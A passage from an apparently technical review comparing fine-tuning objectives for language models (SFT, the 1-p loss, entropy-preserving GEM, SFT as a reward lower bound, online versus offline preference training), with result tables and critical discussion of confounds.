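| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

The ranking reverses between tasks even for a single model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss $1-p$ was better than SFT in mathematics and slightly worse in medicine, and it did not help on the puzzles. There, a looser score that gives credit for nearly correct words fell from 30.2 to 10.2 with $1-p$ but rose to 43.6 with SFT.

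The loss $1 - p$ failed because its gradient is small when the right token has low probability. When that token starts at $p = 0.01$, the gradient on its score is a hundred times smaller than under SFT, and the model hardly begins to learn. After training on the puzzles, the average probability of the training tokens was higher under SFT than under $1 - p$, even though minimizing $1 - p$ is meant to maximize that average. This shows that training failed to reach the optimum of $1 - p$.

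In mathematics, by contrast, training on improbable tokens hurt performance. Dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 and keeping the ordinary SFT loss on the rest gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a score of 38.2 per cent, slightly above the score with $1 - p$. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Li and colleagues traced most of the harm from SFT to the least probable tenth of tokens. Training only on the most probable tenth beat ordinary SFT under every loss they tried. A model can learn little new mathematics from tokens it already predicts almost perfectly, so the gain probably came from making it more consistent in what it could already do, as the temperature reading suggests.

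The paper reports the same reversal on other tasks. A programming model averaged 77.8 per cent with $1 - p$ and 74.7 with SFT. In seven languages with little training text, such as Wolof and Nepali, SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.1 to 16.1 per cent, while $1 - p$ raised it only to 11.5. In general instruction following, an AI judge preferred the model trained with $1 - p$ in 41 per cent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, about half at 7 billion and 57.5 per cent at 14 billion, after a correction for length. The paper says that only model size changed there, but its appendix lists a learning rate fifty times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, which may account for part of the trend.

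The tests also differed in decoding method. The large gains in mathematics were measured with sampling at temperature 1, whereas the medical and puzzle tests used greedy decoding, under which a sharper distribution brings no automatic advantage. The tie in medicine could therefore reflect the decoding as well as the models' middling knowledge. Decoding cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the advantage of $1 - p$ in mathematics also grew steadily as Qwen models went from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

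A test with deliberately corrupted training labels suggests that "strong" and "weak" are not quite the right terms. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 82 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, before any fine-tuning, so it knew the subject. With clean labels, SFT still scored higher, at 95.0 per cent against 93.4 for the alternative objective. When a small amount of the labels was corrupted, SFT fell to 27.0 per cent, while the alternative scored 91.6.

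The drop to 27 per cent, which is close to guessing, is too large to be a faithful fit, because a model that matches a few wrong labels should lose only a few points. Something else in the training must have gone wrong, so the result is little evidence of how SFT behaves with noisy data in general. The clean half is more informative, because the model's knowledge was the same in both halves and only the labels differed. This evidence suggests that results depend on what the unexpected tokens usually are. In clean answers or an unfamiliar script, they are mostly things the model needs to learn, while in long worked solutions they are often slips or one author's phrasing.

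Li and colleagues also prove a theorem that shows the same reversal, but it covers only which loss improves accuracy faster at the first instant of training, not where training ends. For the weak case, it assumes that the model assigns every token equal probability. For the strong case, it assumes that the model's probabilities for the true token and the demonstrated one add up to at least 0.55 at least 70 per cent of the time. The mathematics models roughly met that condition, since they assigned a probability above 0.55 to 73 to 81 per cent of training tokens. The theorem also relies on further simplifications.

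The anchored method's result doesn't fit this pattern well. Llama-2-7B had little medical knowledge, so by the argument above, its training should have relied less on the prior. Instead, it performed best with a loss that favoured the prior, combined with a penalty for moving away from it. Overall, the evidence still favours the narrower criticism that likelihood wastes training on unhelpful tokens when the model already has knowledge of the subject, but is the better loss when the model lacks it.

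### Objectives that keep outputs spread out

Losses such as $1 - p$ aim at a narrower distribution than the demonstrator's. Other researchers consider SFT too narrow already and want a loss that preserves variety, among them the developers of GEM and SED-SFT. GEM comes from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025). In its idealised form it minimises the reverse KL divergence while rewarding entropy:

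$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) - \gamma H(\pi), \qquad \text{with the optimum } \pi(y) \propto q(y)^{1/(1+\gamma)}.$$

This is the demonstrator's distribution at a temperature of $1 + \gamma$, which is flatter than the original. With $\gamma = 1$, the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the worked example become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The good answer loses probability because rewarding entropy spreads probability over answers regardless of their quality. Even with four draws, the probability of finding the good answer at least once falls from 0.97 to 0.92.

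Such a loss can still help in practice, because favouring higher entropy counteracts the narrowing of the output distribution that a single answer per prompt or many epochs can cause. The right strength for this effect depends on how much the distribution has narrowed, which developers seldom measure.

Li and colleagues class both GEM and $1 - p$ as prior-leaning because they reduce the pressure to fit improbable tokens. But GEM's optimum is flatter than the data, while that of $1 - p$ puts all the probability on a single token. Their supporters disagree partly about what counts as success. The papers on Dynamic Fine-Tuning and its relatives mainly report the accuracy of a single sample, which sharpening raises whenever the most common answer is right. Supporters of variety look at what several samples contain, for use in Best-of-N or later reinforcement learning. Malladi and colleagues'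 modified SFT, for example, mostly improved pass@16 and not pass@1. A developer who will show users one answer can reasonably choose the opposite loss, for the same data, from a developer who will filter fifty.

### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

Reweighting tokens still leaves output quality out of the loss. Reinforcement learning includes it by training the model to raise the expected score of its own answers. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning on selected data is closer to reinforcement learning than it appears.

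Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the candidate demonstrations, and let $R$ be 1 for an answer that passes the selection and 0 for one that fails. The argument needs only the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, applied to $u = \pi/\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\Big(1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[R \log \pi] + \text{constant}.$$

The model-dependent term on the right is the model's average log-probability on the selected demonstrations, multiplied by the share of demonstrations that passed. SFT on selected data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. If only the good answer passes, the worked example gives the following numbers.

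| Model's probability of the good answer | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (pretrained) | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| 0.6 (same as the unselected data) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The bound is exact when the model matches the unselected data and loosens as the model moves away from that data. Here, the model that maximizes the bound is also the best possible model.

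Information about quality enters the bound only through $R$. Without filtering, when every answer counts as a success, the bound becomes $1 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$, and raising it means copying all the data, good and bad. The result therefore justifies filtering followed by SFT, but gives no reason to expect SFT on unfiltered demonstrations to do more than copy them.

Qin and Springenberg then tighten the bound by reweighting the demonstrations as the model moves away from the data. They report a score of 66.7 per cent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Other groups reported weaker results. Wu and colleagues tested the method on five models and found that it beat SFT on four and lost to Dynamic Fine-Tuning on four. In Zhu and colleagues' medical test, it was no better than SFT and took about 16 times as long.

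In the bound, a rejected answer has $R = 0$ and drops out of the sum, so the model never learns to avoid it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from stored samples, points out that training without negative examples encourages the model to stay close to its data, which limits the model's progress until it generates new samples.

### Why training on a reward often does better

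Comparisons with reinforcement learning rarely hold everything else equal. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four solutions to each of 100,000 problems and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these solutions scored 24.0 per cent and Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored 35.4. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, scored 28.7 and 32.0. All four methods used a check on the model's own answers. Dynamic Fine-Tuning on the original demonstrations, without this check, scored 31.6, almost as high as GRPO.

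That near-tie is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it looks. The team ran each algorithm in only one configuration and sampled at temperature 1 in all the tests, which helps any method that sharpens the model. In medicine, Zhu and colleagues found a wide gap between two reinforcement learning algorithms, with GRPO scoring 32.5 per cent and DAPO 42.3. The anchored method scored 42.0 and took 0.65 hours to train, compared with 21.6 for DAPO. Starting DAPO from the anchored model gave 44.1 per cent, but starting it from the SFT model gave 40.2, less than DAPO achieved alone.

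Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, designed a much cleaner but slightly different comparison. They used human preferences between pairs of Reddit summaries to compare offline and online versions of direct preference optimisation. The offline version trained on the human pairs directly. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs to predict people's preferences. The language model then wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and they trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries for each post.

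| Training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% |
| Offline | 49.7% |
| Offline, two epochs | 52.2% |
| Online, starting from SFT | 56.1% |
| Online, starting from the offline model | 59.3% |

Offline and online training used the same human labels, starting model, loss and number of training steps. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and only the online model beat the human summaries by a clear margin.

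The result is puzzling because the reward model contains no information beyond what was in the human pairs, and sampling from a model adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training reach the same result if the reward models and the language models can express the same set of scoring rules and training finds the exact optimum. They considered six explanations for the gap in practice and found most support for the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network needs fewer examples to learn to judge. Online training first learns a simple reward model and then searches only among language models that score well under it, while offline training has to search among all possible language models for a good one.

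In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries needs a smaller model than writing them. The explanation also predicts that the gap will close when judging is no easier than writing. Online training added about one point with two-word summaries, and nothing when the score was word overlap with a human summary that the model could not see.

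Both predictions came true, but the second result has another explanation. Overlap with an unseen text is hard to predict, so the reward model may have been poor, and ranking summaries with it would then not help, however hard summaries are to write. Two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement of any kind. The account is plausible and has survived more tests than its rivals, but only on one task with small models.

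It also concerns likelihood fitted to preferences, whereas SFT fits demonstrations. The rise from 26.2 to 49.7 per cent in the table came from adding both preference labels and further training, so it is not evidence that the SFT loss is worse than another loss on equal data. Comparisons in this area differ a good deal in what they hold fixed.

| Comparison | Same human or teacher data? | Same computation? | Extra information |
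|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and Dynamic Fine-Tuning, Wu and colleagues | Yes | Almost | None |
| SFT and $1 - p$, Li and colleagues | Yes | Almost | None |
| SFT and anchored training, Zhu and colleagues | Yes | 24% more time, twice the memory | The pretrained model's probabilities |
| SFT on demonstrations and GRPO, Wu and colleagues | No | No | Checks on the model's own answers |
| Offline and online training, Swamy and colleagues | Yes | No, because of sampling and the reward model | None from people |

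An external reward, such as a unit test or a new human rating, adds information. It applies to answers that no demonstrator wrote, including the model's own mistakes, and it can resolve cases like Hanneke and colleagues' three-answer example, where no number of correct demonstrations is enough. A reward model trained on existing labels adds no new information, so its advantage must come from making better use of the data people have already supplied.
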